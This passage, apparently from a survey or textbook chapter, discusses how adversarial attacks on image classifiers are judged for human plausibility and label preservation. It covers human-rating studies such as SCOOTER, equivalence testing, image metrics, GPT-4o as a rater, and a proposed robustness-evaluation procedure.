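Distribution distances need no matching pairs. They measure whether a set of attacked images resembles a set of real ones. The Fréchet distance, used earlier for edited photographs and LiDAR scans, summarises each set by the mean m and covariance matrix C of its features:

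‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

A set of images can get a good score even if a few of them look obviously altered. If one photograph in a thousand has a bright purple stain, the mean and covariance barely change, although anyone would notice the stain. Unaltered images can also get a bad score. For example, a set of real photographs that shows only dogs scores badly when compared with a set of all kinds of photographs.

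### Asking people about one image at a time

Fazlija and colleagues built SCOOTER to measure whether attacked images pass as unmodified ones. They started with 2,966 ImageNet photographs that showed a single labelled object and no visible editing. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which had been the most robust ResNet-50 on RobustBench at a budget of 4/255. It classified all the photographs correctly with high confidence. An attack usually has to change an image more to fool such a model than to fool an ordinary one.

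They tested six unrestricted attacks. SemanticAdv shifts the colours of the whole picture, while cAdv and NCF recolour parts of it. DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models. AdvPP is the 2023 attack by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik described earlier.

Each participant went through three stages online:

1. A colour-vision test and a comprehension check, in which they had to find the modified image in at least five of six pairs.
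2. The main test, with 50 real photographs and 50 successful adversarial examples from one attack, in random order. Participants rated each image from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).
3. Six attention checks, hidden among the images. Fazlija and colleagues excluded anyone who failed two or more.

The first six experiments had 346 eligible participants, 50 to 74 per attack. They gave 17,300 ratings of real images and 17,300 of attacked ones. A seventh experiment, with 50 more people, tested GA-DMI-FSA, a transfer attack. The last column of the table is the difference between the two average ratings.

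| Attack | Success rate | Attacked images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-DMI-FSA | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

The gap between the ratings of real and attacked images is a better basis for comparing attacks than the ratings of attacked images alone, because real photographs also scored lower when the attack was harder to spot. People who had seen AdvPP's images became less sure about all the images, including the real ones. They also took longer, averaging 8.3 seconds per image, compared with about 6 seconds in the experiments on recoloured images.

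### What the equivalence test can show

An ordinary significance test cannot show that two sets of images look equally real. It asks whether the average ratings differ, and a study with few participants may miss a difference that exists. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the ratings differ by more than a chosen margin. It consists of two one-sided tests:

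1. Test whether the data rule out that real images score at least 0.2 higher than attacked ones.
2. Test whether the data rule out that attacked images score at least 0.2 higher than real ones.

The images count as equivalent only if both tests are significant. At the 5% significance level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

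To choose the margin, Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments. In the most variable experiment, the groups' average rating of real photographs ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, or roughly 0.2 on either side of the overall average of 0.92. The margin therefore reflects how much ratings fluctuate between groups, not how large a gap would matter in practice.

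All seven attacks failed the first test. Fazlija and colleagues treat this as significant evidence that people can tell the images apart, but a failed equivalence test does not by itself show a difference. If the measured gap is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.15, the 90% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.3, and the data show neither equivalence nor a difference. By contrast, a gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.02 is clearly different from zero but still well within the margin.

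The seventh experiment shows that this is a practical concern. Its two p-values imply a standard error of about 0.2 for the gap in average rating between real and attacked images. With an error that large, the test would fail even if the gap were zero, though ratings would probably vary less if nobody could tell the images apart.

For every attack, people could on average tell the images from real ones. The gaps are 5 to 14 times the margin, and the p-values also support a difference. In a one-sided test, the p-value for the opposite claim is one minus the reported value. For GA-DMI-FSA, the reported value is 0.99985, so the p-value for a gap larger than 0.2 is about 0.00015. For the other six attacks, the reported value rounds to 1.000, so the p-value for a gap larger than 0.2 is 0.0005 or less.

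AdvPP's average of −0.52 lies halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified", and real photographs in the same experiment averaged only halfway from "unsure" to "probably real", so the gap of 1.1 does not mean that everyone spotted every image. NCF, whose recolouring was often strong and covered the whole picture, averaged close to "definitely modified".

The instructions may have made recoloured images easier to reject. They told participants to rate images with unusual or unnatural colours as modified, even if the colours were consistent. Without those instructions, someone who came across a photograph of a reddish lizard might assume that the light was odd.

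### Success and visibility

In Fazlija and colleagues' results, the more successful attacks tended to be more visible, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between success rate and the gap across the seven attacks. They nevertheless conclude that an attack's success rate does not correlate with how well its changes escape notice.

Part of this may be a selection effect, because participants rated only images that had fooled the model. An attack with a success rate of 8% contributes the easiest images, where a small change was enough, whereas NCF contributes nearly all of its images. It would be fairer to compare the attacks on images where all of them succeeded.

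An image's rating was at most weakly correlated with how many other models it fooled. Fazlija and colleagues tested the images on four classifiers without adversarial training and found rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08.

### How image metrics compare with the ratings

NCF had the worst gap in the human ratings but the best overall score on the automated metrics. That score combined eight measures. Three were distribution distances, including the Fréchet distance, and one was TOPIQ, a learned metric that compares an image with its original. The other four counted how many attacked images lie near real ones in a network's feature space, or how many real images lie near attacked ones. For each measure, an attack earned five points for first place and none for last. NCF earned 31 points, AdvPP 17 and ACA 11.

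The sets differed greatly in size, which weakens this evidence against distribution distances. Fazlija and colleagues used every successful adversarial example, about 2,735 images for NCF and 241 for AdvPP. A set of 241 images covers at most 241 of roughly 1,000 classes, so its average features differ from those of the full set even if every image looks perfect. The Fréchet distance is also biased upwards for small samples. It was 147 for NCF, 1,329 for SemanticAdv with about 420 images, and 1,865 for AdvPP. Smaller sets had larger distances for every attack except cAdv.

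The kernel distance is a version of the MMD described earlier, and its standard estimator does not have this bias. The kernel distance ranked SemanticAdv first, AdvPP second and NCF third, which is closer to the human ranking but still places NCF ahead of ACA and DiffAttack. Repeating the comparison with equal numbers of images made from the same originals would show how much of the disagreement with the human ranking remains.

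Metrics that score each image against its original avoid the problem of set size. Fazlija and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the human ratings and 15 such metrics, separately for each of the first six attacks. TOPIQ agreed best with people on four of them, but its correlation was 0.46 for SemanticAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and at most 0.14 for the rest, with a slightly negative value for cAdv. SSIM was the worst of the 15 metrics on SemanticAdv, at 0.07.

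Noise in the human ratings explains some of these low values. NCF's 1,839 images received about 3,050 ratings in total, so a typical image's average came from one or two people. No metric could correlate strongly with averages that unreliable. But AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each, and the best correlation was still only 0.10. The metrics therefore seem least useful for AdvPP, which people found the hardest of the six attacks to spot.

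*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) also found norms unsuitable, but was more favourable to image-quality metrics, calling them a solid alternative based on its own tests with people. It was concerned with visual fidelity, meaning how well an altered image preserves the original. Metrics that compare an image with its original should be better at measuring this than at judging whether a picture looks modified when seen without the original.

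### Vision-language models as raters

Fazlija and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images and text, to rate each picture using their instructions and the same scale. It gave positive ratings to 96% of the real photographs. It gave negative ratings to 89 to 95% of the images from the three recolouring attacks and DiffAttack, 61% of ACA's, and only 29% of AdvPP's. On average, it rated AdvPP's images 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people rated them −0.52.

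GPT-4o could therefore screen out obvious failures cheaply. Rating 2,966 images would cost about $4.90, versus about $293 for a human study. But a good rating from GPT-4o was poor evidence that people would also rate the image well, and researchers most need an answer for the images it rates well. Newer models may do better, but each would need its own comparison with human ratings.

There is little other evidence on model raters. In *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026), a panel of vision-language models judged one satellite image with artificial haze. Of their votes, 19 (51%) called it manipulated and 18 called it natural. Of 30 people, 21 (70%) called it artificial. With so few votes, the difference could be chance.

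### How small must pixel noise be to escape notice?

A norm still gives a rough idea of how visible a perturbation is if only its size changes, not its kind. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked whether each had been perturbed. Participants recognised the perturbation more than 80% of the time at 8/255, in a majority of cases at 4/255, and almost never at 1/255. They can't simply have answered "perturbed" every time, since they missed the faintest perturbations.

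The task made detection easier. Participants first saw a clean image next to one perturbed by 8/255, so they knew what to look for. Each person then judged five versions of each of ten photographs, one clean and four perturbed, and could remember a cleaner version of the same bird.

Other studies found much lower rates:

| Study | Task | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Judge one bird photograph at a time | over 50% | over 80% | – |
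| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack* | Find the perturbed face among three choices | 35% | 61% | – |
| *Pushing the Frontier* | Judge one image at a time, half of them perturbed | – | 27% | 42% |

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested whether people could see the noise. At 4/255, participants did no better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. At 8/255, they were right 61% of the time, which means they saw the noise about 41% of the time if everyone who didn't see it guessed.

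*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested M-Attack-V2, an attack on vision-language models. Its detection rate at 16/255 was only half what Redgrave and Czajka found at 8/255. Differences in the attacks, the pictures and the participants' preparation could all contribute, and no study has varied them one at a time.

The same paper compared four attacks at 16/255. Participants saw 40 images, all of them perturbed, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of AnyAttack's images, 54% of SSA-CWA's and about 30% of those from each version of M-Attack. Because participants had to pick half the images, the four rates had to average 50% however visible the noise was. The rates therefore rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice any of them.

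The position and pattern of a change also matter. In *IAP* (2025), 28 participants spotted 94.5% of ordinary adversarial patches, but only 4.2% of patches that the attack had placed and patterned to be hard to see.

Larger changes can be acceptable in some settings. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts looked at physical adversarial examples, and most judged an L∞ perturbation of 16/255 imperceptible. Six people are too few to estimate a detection rate.

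Judgements also depend on the observer. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) asked 127 people how much they thought each image had been altered, using attacks with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. People who had never heard of adversarial examples were more suspicious overall than people who had, but both groups ranked the attacks in the same order. Rankings may therefore carry over between groups of observers better than detection rates do.

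### Labels and hurried viewers

None of these experiments asked people what the altered image showed. Fazlija and colleagues require an unrestricted adversarial example to keep its label, but their participants rated only whether it looked modified. ACA often produced a new picture that only vaguely resembled the original, with the main object drawn abstractly, so some of its pictures may have lost their original label.

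The ratings also come from people who were looking for alterations. In the SCOOTER experiments, participants had read a description of common kinds of editing, passed a test on it, and spent six to eight seconds on each image. Someone scrolling through photographs or checking hundreds of uploads would probably notice less. The study by Sen and colleagues is even further from those conditions, because participants could return to the original at any time.

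Shortening the viewing time would test this, as long as the question stayed the same. Fazlija and colleagues mention a 2018 study by Elsayed and colleagues that limited viewing time, but it tested whether people misclassified the perturbed images, not whether they noticed the perturbation.

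## How should a robustness evaluation account for plausibility?

An evaluation should first check that people still give the altered inputs their original labels. Otherwise it marks the model wrong for giving the same answers as people, and right for ignoring changes that matter. Whether the inputs must also look plausible depends on who or what inspects them. If no person or system does, visible static works as well for the attacker as a natural-looking change.

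Every added condition makes an attack harder, so a low success rate under a plausibility constraint does not show that the model is robust.

### Attacked images that people also misread

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that people misread about 10% of CIFAR-10 images attacked within the usual budget of 8/255. They trained what was then the most robust classifier for that budget, which labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack. They examined only the 2,629 attacked images that it got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 assigned each one to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high.

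The three people were right about 64% of these images on average. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, hence the estimate of 10%. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would reach 85.31%.

The attack did not cause all of these errors. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and the reported drop in accuracy implies that the three people misread more than a tenth of the same images without any perturbation. The selection also favours hard images. Judging by its 93.68% accuracy on clean images, the classifier got about 632 of the 2,629 wrong before the attack.

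An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the classifier. Without the invalid images, the classifier's accuracy rises from 73.71% to

7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 79.49%.

Removing an image does not rule out a valid adversarial example near the same original, which a better attack might find. The classifier's accuracy stays at 73.71% if such an example exists for each of the 727 removed images, and rises to 80.98% if none exists, because the classifier then withstands the attack on all of them.

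Evaluators must also repeat the check for each model, because an attack produces different images for each. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that perturbations generated using adversarially trained networks fool people more easily, so invalid images may become more common as models become more robust. Extrapolating from their training runs, they predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. This is close to their estimate of human accuracy, but both figures are rough.

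The correction covered only the classifier's errors, so it could only raise accuracy. It did not cover images whose content had changed while the classifier kept its original answer, which a benchmark counts as correct.

### Small changes that alter the correct label

An invariance-based example is an input changed so that its correct label changes but the model's answer does not. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple case. Suppose a classifier for handwritten digits first rounds every pixel to black or white. This removes most small perturbations, so the classifier does well in an L∞ test. But an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding grey strokes just below the rounding threshold. A person sees the 4, but rounding erases the strokes, so the classifier gives the same answer as before.

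Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, automated the search for such changes on MNIST. Their version for the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels, works as follows:

1. Take a test digit and look through the training digits of other classes. Shift and rotate each one slightly to find the closest match.
2. Mark the pixels in which the two images differ and group them into clusters.
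3. Copy only some of the clusters into the original, enough to give it the shape of the other digit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit gave it the same new label. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand within the L∞ limits.

| Permitted change | Relabelled, automatic search | Relabelled, edited by hand |
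|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (26 of 784 on average) | 55 of 100 | – |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21 of 100 | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37 of 100 | 88% |

The figure of 55 out of 100 measures only how people responded, because the search did not involve a model. Tramèr and colleagues then gave the relabelled digits to several classifiers. For digits with few changed pixels, an ordinary network agreed with people 80% of the time, compared with 38 to 58% for three defended models. For digits from the 0.3 search, the ordinary network agreed only 33% of the time, and a network trained on PGD examples never did.

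Even a defence with a mathematical guarantee often disagreed with people about altered digits. It was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits when every pixel may change by up to 0.4. On the 100 digits from the automatic search at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time, which a benchmark would record as 96% accuracy. But it agreed with people on only 63% of those digits, and on 12% of the digits edited by hand. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the limit changes which digit the image shows.

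Networks trained on PGD examples agreed with people less often as the training budget grew, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data helped, but not enough to close the gap.

### Why no budget is right for every change

A norm does not order images by similarity the way people do. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different label. No norm has this property for photographs. A perturbation that replaces a small bird with a pineapple can have the same L2 norm as random noise that nobody would notice.

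Suppose the smallest change that turns x into another class has size ε*. A test with a budget below ε* misses larger changes that preserve the label, such as a shift or a new background. If the budget is above ε*, the test scores the model higher for ignoring changes that alter the label.

A better distance would reduce the conflict, but finding a perfect one is as hard as the original classification task. Given a perfectly aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, we could classify any image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

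The perturbation budgets in current use may be large enough to change what people see in an image. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255, a common limit in transfer tests, that makes a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. They also cite a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, yet some defences aim to withstand changes of 32/255.

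### Who inspects the input?

Plausibility matters only if an implausible input would get the attacker caught or stopped. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish five limits on what an attacker may submit:

| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody may be able to tell the input from a given original | They found no convincing one |
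| A given input must keep its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must look real | Getting a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| The input must contain something the attacker needs | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People watching a pirated match want the attack to succeed, so they will accept an obvious border or odd cropping, but guards will not accept an obvious mask. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone has no audience and can show it anything. Even meaningless static has a correct label here, "not the owner", so a plausibility requirement would exclude attacks that work.

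This is a reason to keep searching for the worst input, however strange it looks. Norm-bounded tests do this near ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues explain that when the allowed changes are small, the evaluator can give every altered image the label of its original without asking anyone to check it. Jacobsen and colleagues still consider norm-bounded robustness "a useful benchmark task" despite their own results. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, adds that research on small perturbations can reveal basic weaknesses of neural networks that may later matter for security.

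The opposing view is that these tests measure security poorly. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood every attack within its L∞ budget of 0.3. They changed only background pixels at least three steps away from the bright strokes of the digit, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, with a median of six tries and no knowledge of the network. Both kinds of change were visible but left the digits readable.

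An attacker may only need to submit ordinary, unchanged inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Adversarial training often makes this easier. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's review misclassifies 6.4% of unchanged images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model, so an attacker submitting random photographs would find an error after about 16 attempts instead of 200.

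Norm tests are therefore good for finding failures but not for ruling them out. One valid adversarial example within the norm limit proves that the model can fail, but a model with no such examples may still fail on a rotated image, a disguise or a line through the background.

Goodfellow also objects to judging a model by either kind of accuracy alone and suggests weighting them by how often attacks occur. Suppose the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets every attacked image wrong, while the most robust one is right on 75.28%. If a share p of inputs are attacks, the robust model is more accurate overall when

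93.6(1 − p) + 75.28p > 99.5(1 − p),

which requires p to be above about 7.3%. An inspector who stops implausible attacks before they reach the model lowers p and so favours the ordinary model.

### Tests without a fixed norm

Perceptual adversarial training replaces the norm with a learned distance such as LPIPS. For each training image, it searches within a set distance for the image with the highest loss, then trains on that image with the original label. This allows large pixel changes that the learned distance measures as small. But such distances use neural networks, which adversarial noise can mislead, as described earlier. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it is circular to use a network to define a test of whether networks are reliable.

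They suggest a simpler short-term test. The evaluator collects several families of changes that preserve the label, such as rotations, altered backgrounds and added lines, and withholds at least one family from training. Accuracy on the withheld families shows whether the defence works against changes its designers did not prepare for.

Many defences would probably do badly, since training on pixel attacks gave little protection against attacks that search a generator. The evaluator should also search each withheld family for its most damaging member, because random members are too mild to represent what an intelligent attacker would choose.

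In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest that removes the limits. A model has to tell birds from bicycles but may abstain. Attackers see the model's code and weights and may submit any image. An attack wins if all the human judges agree that the image clearly shows one of the two and the model confidently classifies it as the other. To stop a model from abstaining on everything, it must correctly classify at least 80% of a private set of clean images. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win the main prize.

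Under these rules, people judge every image, which solves the label problem. The images do not have to be plausible, so a bird made of coloured squares would count if the judges recognised it without hesitation.

A warm-up round used three fixed attacks. The project page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists the accuracies below for models that may abstain on 20% of the images. The spatial attack shifts and rotates the image, and SPSA is a gradient-free attack with an L∞ budget.

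| Model | Clean | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet, bird or bicycle | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Best entry (December 2019), bird or bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Small PGD-trained network, two MNIST digits | 100% | 0% | 19.6% | 0% |

The perfect scores do not show that the best entry would survive the open contest, because its designers knew which attacks it would face in the warm-up. Brown and colleagues had expected some warm-up defences to overfit to the fixed attacks and fail against others. The page still describes the open contest as a future phase. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, nobody updated the project's code between September 2020 and July 2024.

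### Success curves

Dai and colleagues recommend comparing attacks over a range of budgets because a success rate at one budget doesn't show how an attack performs at others.

The choice of metric can change which attack looks better. In one comparison at success rates of about 63%, CAME, an attack designed to be hard to see, scored slightly better than TESSER on LPIPS (0.156 compared with 0.162), but TESSER scored clearly better on the naturalness metric NIQE (5.32 compared with 6.40). Lower is better on both metrics. A curve that uses human ratings avoids choosing a metric but costs more.

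For a plausibility threshold t, the curve can show

S(t) is the share of test inputs for which the attack found an example that fools the model, keeps the input's true label and has a plausibility rating of at least t.

The curve can only fall as t rises. If the evaluation limits distortion instead, success should rise as the limit is relaxed. If success falls, the search has probably missed solutions that it found under the stricter limit, or the larger changes have altered more labels.

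Ideally, the evaluator reruns the attack under each plausibility threshold. An attack that ignores plausibility stops at the first example that works, although a plausible one may exist nearby. Filtering its results afterwards therefore gives a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve at that threshold.

### A procedure

An evaluation that separates these questions could proceed as follows:

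1. State who or what inspects the input, how closely, and whether they can compare it with an original. If nobody inspects it, drop the plausibility condition but keep the label check.
2. Choose the test inputs before running any attack, and divide every success count by this same total.
3. Run an attack limited only by the size of the change, a smooth attack and an on-manifold attack. Aim each at the whole system, including any filter or detector, and count an input as broken if any of them succeeds.
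4. Draw a random sample of each attack's successes. Draw another from the altered inputs on which the model kept its answer, because some of their correct labels may have changed.
5. Ask people what each sampled input shows, with "unclear" as a possible answer. Ask separately whether it looks altered, and mix in unaltered inputs for comparison.
6. Plot the success curves with confidence intervals, and report how many inputs failed the label check and how many failed only the plausibility check.

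An evaluation should separate adversarial examples whose true label has changed from those that only look odd. Predicting the new label is not an error in any setting, but misclassifying an odd-looking input is an error that matters wherever no person inspects the inputs.

### Two attacks on 1,000 images

Suppose a model labels 1,000 test images correctly. Attack A can change pixels freely within a budget and fools the model on 900 images, of which 180 are valid and plausible. Attack B uses a smoothness prior and fools the model on 400 images, of which 280 are valid and plausible. The two middle rows of the table add invented numbers to complete the curves.

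| Condition | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the model | 900 (90%) | 400 (40%) |
| Also keeps its label | 810 (81%) | 380 (38%) |
| Also passes a lenient plausibility threshold | 450 (45%) | 340 (34%) |
| Also passes a strict plausibility threshold | 180 (18%) | 280 (28%) |

A is more than twice as successful as B by the usual measure, but B leads by 28% to 18% under the strict threshold. The share of successes that pass the strict threshold is 20% for A and 70% for B. This share would be misleading on its own, because an attack that fooled the model on only ten images could score 100%.

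The reversal holds only if the inspector is reliable. If the inspector accepts everything above the strict threshold but also misses a share u of the valid images below it, A succeeds on 180 + 630u images and B on 280 + 100u. The two are equal at u = 100/530, or about 19%, and above that A is again the greater threat.

People don't need to judge every image. If they judge 200 random successes from each attack and the shares are as above, the 95% interval is about 136 to 224 images for A and 262 to 298 for B, so the reversal is clear. With only 20 judgements per attack, the intervals would be roughly 24 to 336 and 202 to 358, and the order would remain uncertain. These intervals include only the uncertainty from judging a sample of the successes. Generalising to new photographs adds more uncertainty, because only 1,000 were tested. Even if people judged every success, A's rate would be 18%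 plus or minus 2.4 percentage points, and B's 28% plus or minus 2.8.

### Why a weak constrained attack is not a strong defence

If a report gave only B's result, readers might conclude that the model is 72% accurate under plausible attacks. That figure is too high if A produced valid and plausible examples for any images where B did not. Together, the two attacks produced such examples for between 280 and 460 of the 1,000 images, so the model's accuracy against both is between 54% and 72%. A third attack could lower it further. If nobody inspects the inputs, A alone reduces accuracy to 19%.

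The earlier experiment with self-crossing curves shows how large the difference can be, since an attack on the codes did little harm to a network that failed under tiny pixel changes. The network's high accuracy under the attack on the codes is evidence of how it handles natural curves, but not of how it would handle an attacker who can edit pixels.

A constrained attack can also fail because its search is poor. In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini counts more than 30 published defences that he has broken. A prior adds new ways for the search to fail. For example, a penalty with too much weight can keep the attack from finding an input that the model misclassifies.

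Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign they call hardness inversion, in which a defence appears more robust against a stronger attacker than a weaker one. If a smooth attack succeeds more often than an unrestricted attack with the same budget and model access, the unrestricted search has missed perturbations that would have worked, because the smooth perturbations were also available to it.

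A smooth attack may succeed less often than an unrestricted one because of the constraint or because the search was poor. To tell these apart, the evaluator can loosen the constraint gradually and check that the success rate rises to the unrestricted rate. The evaluator can also run the attack for more steps and from several starting points, including the unrestricted solution after smoothing or projection, and can test the same attack on an undefended model. If the attack rarely succeeds there either, its failure against the defended model is not evidence that the defence works.
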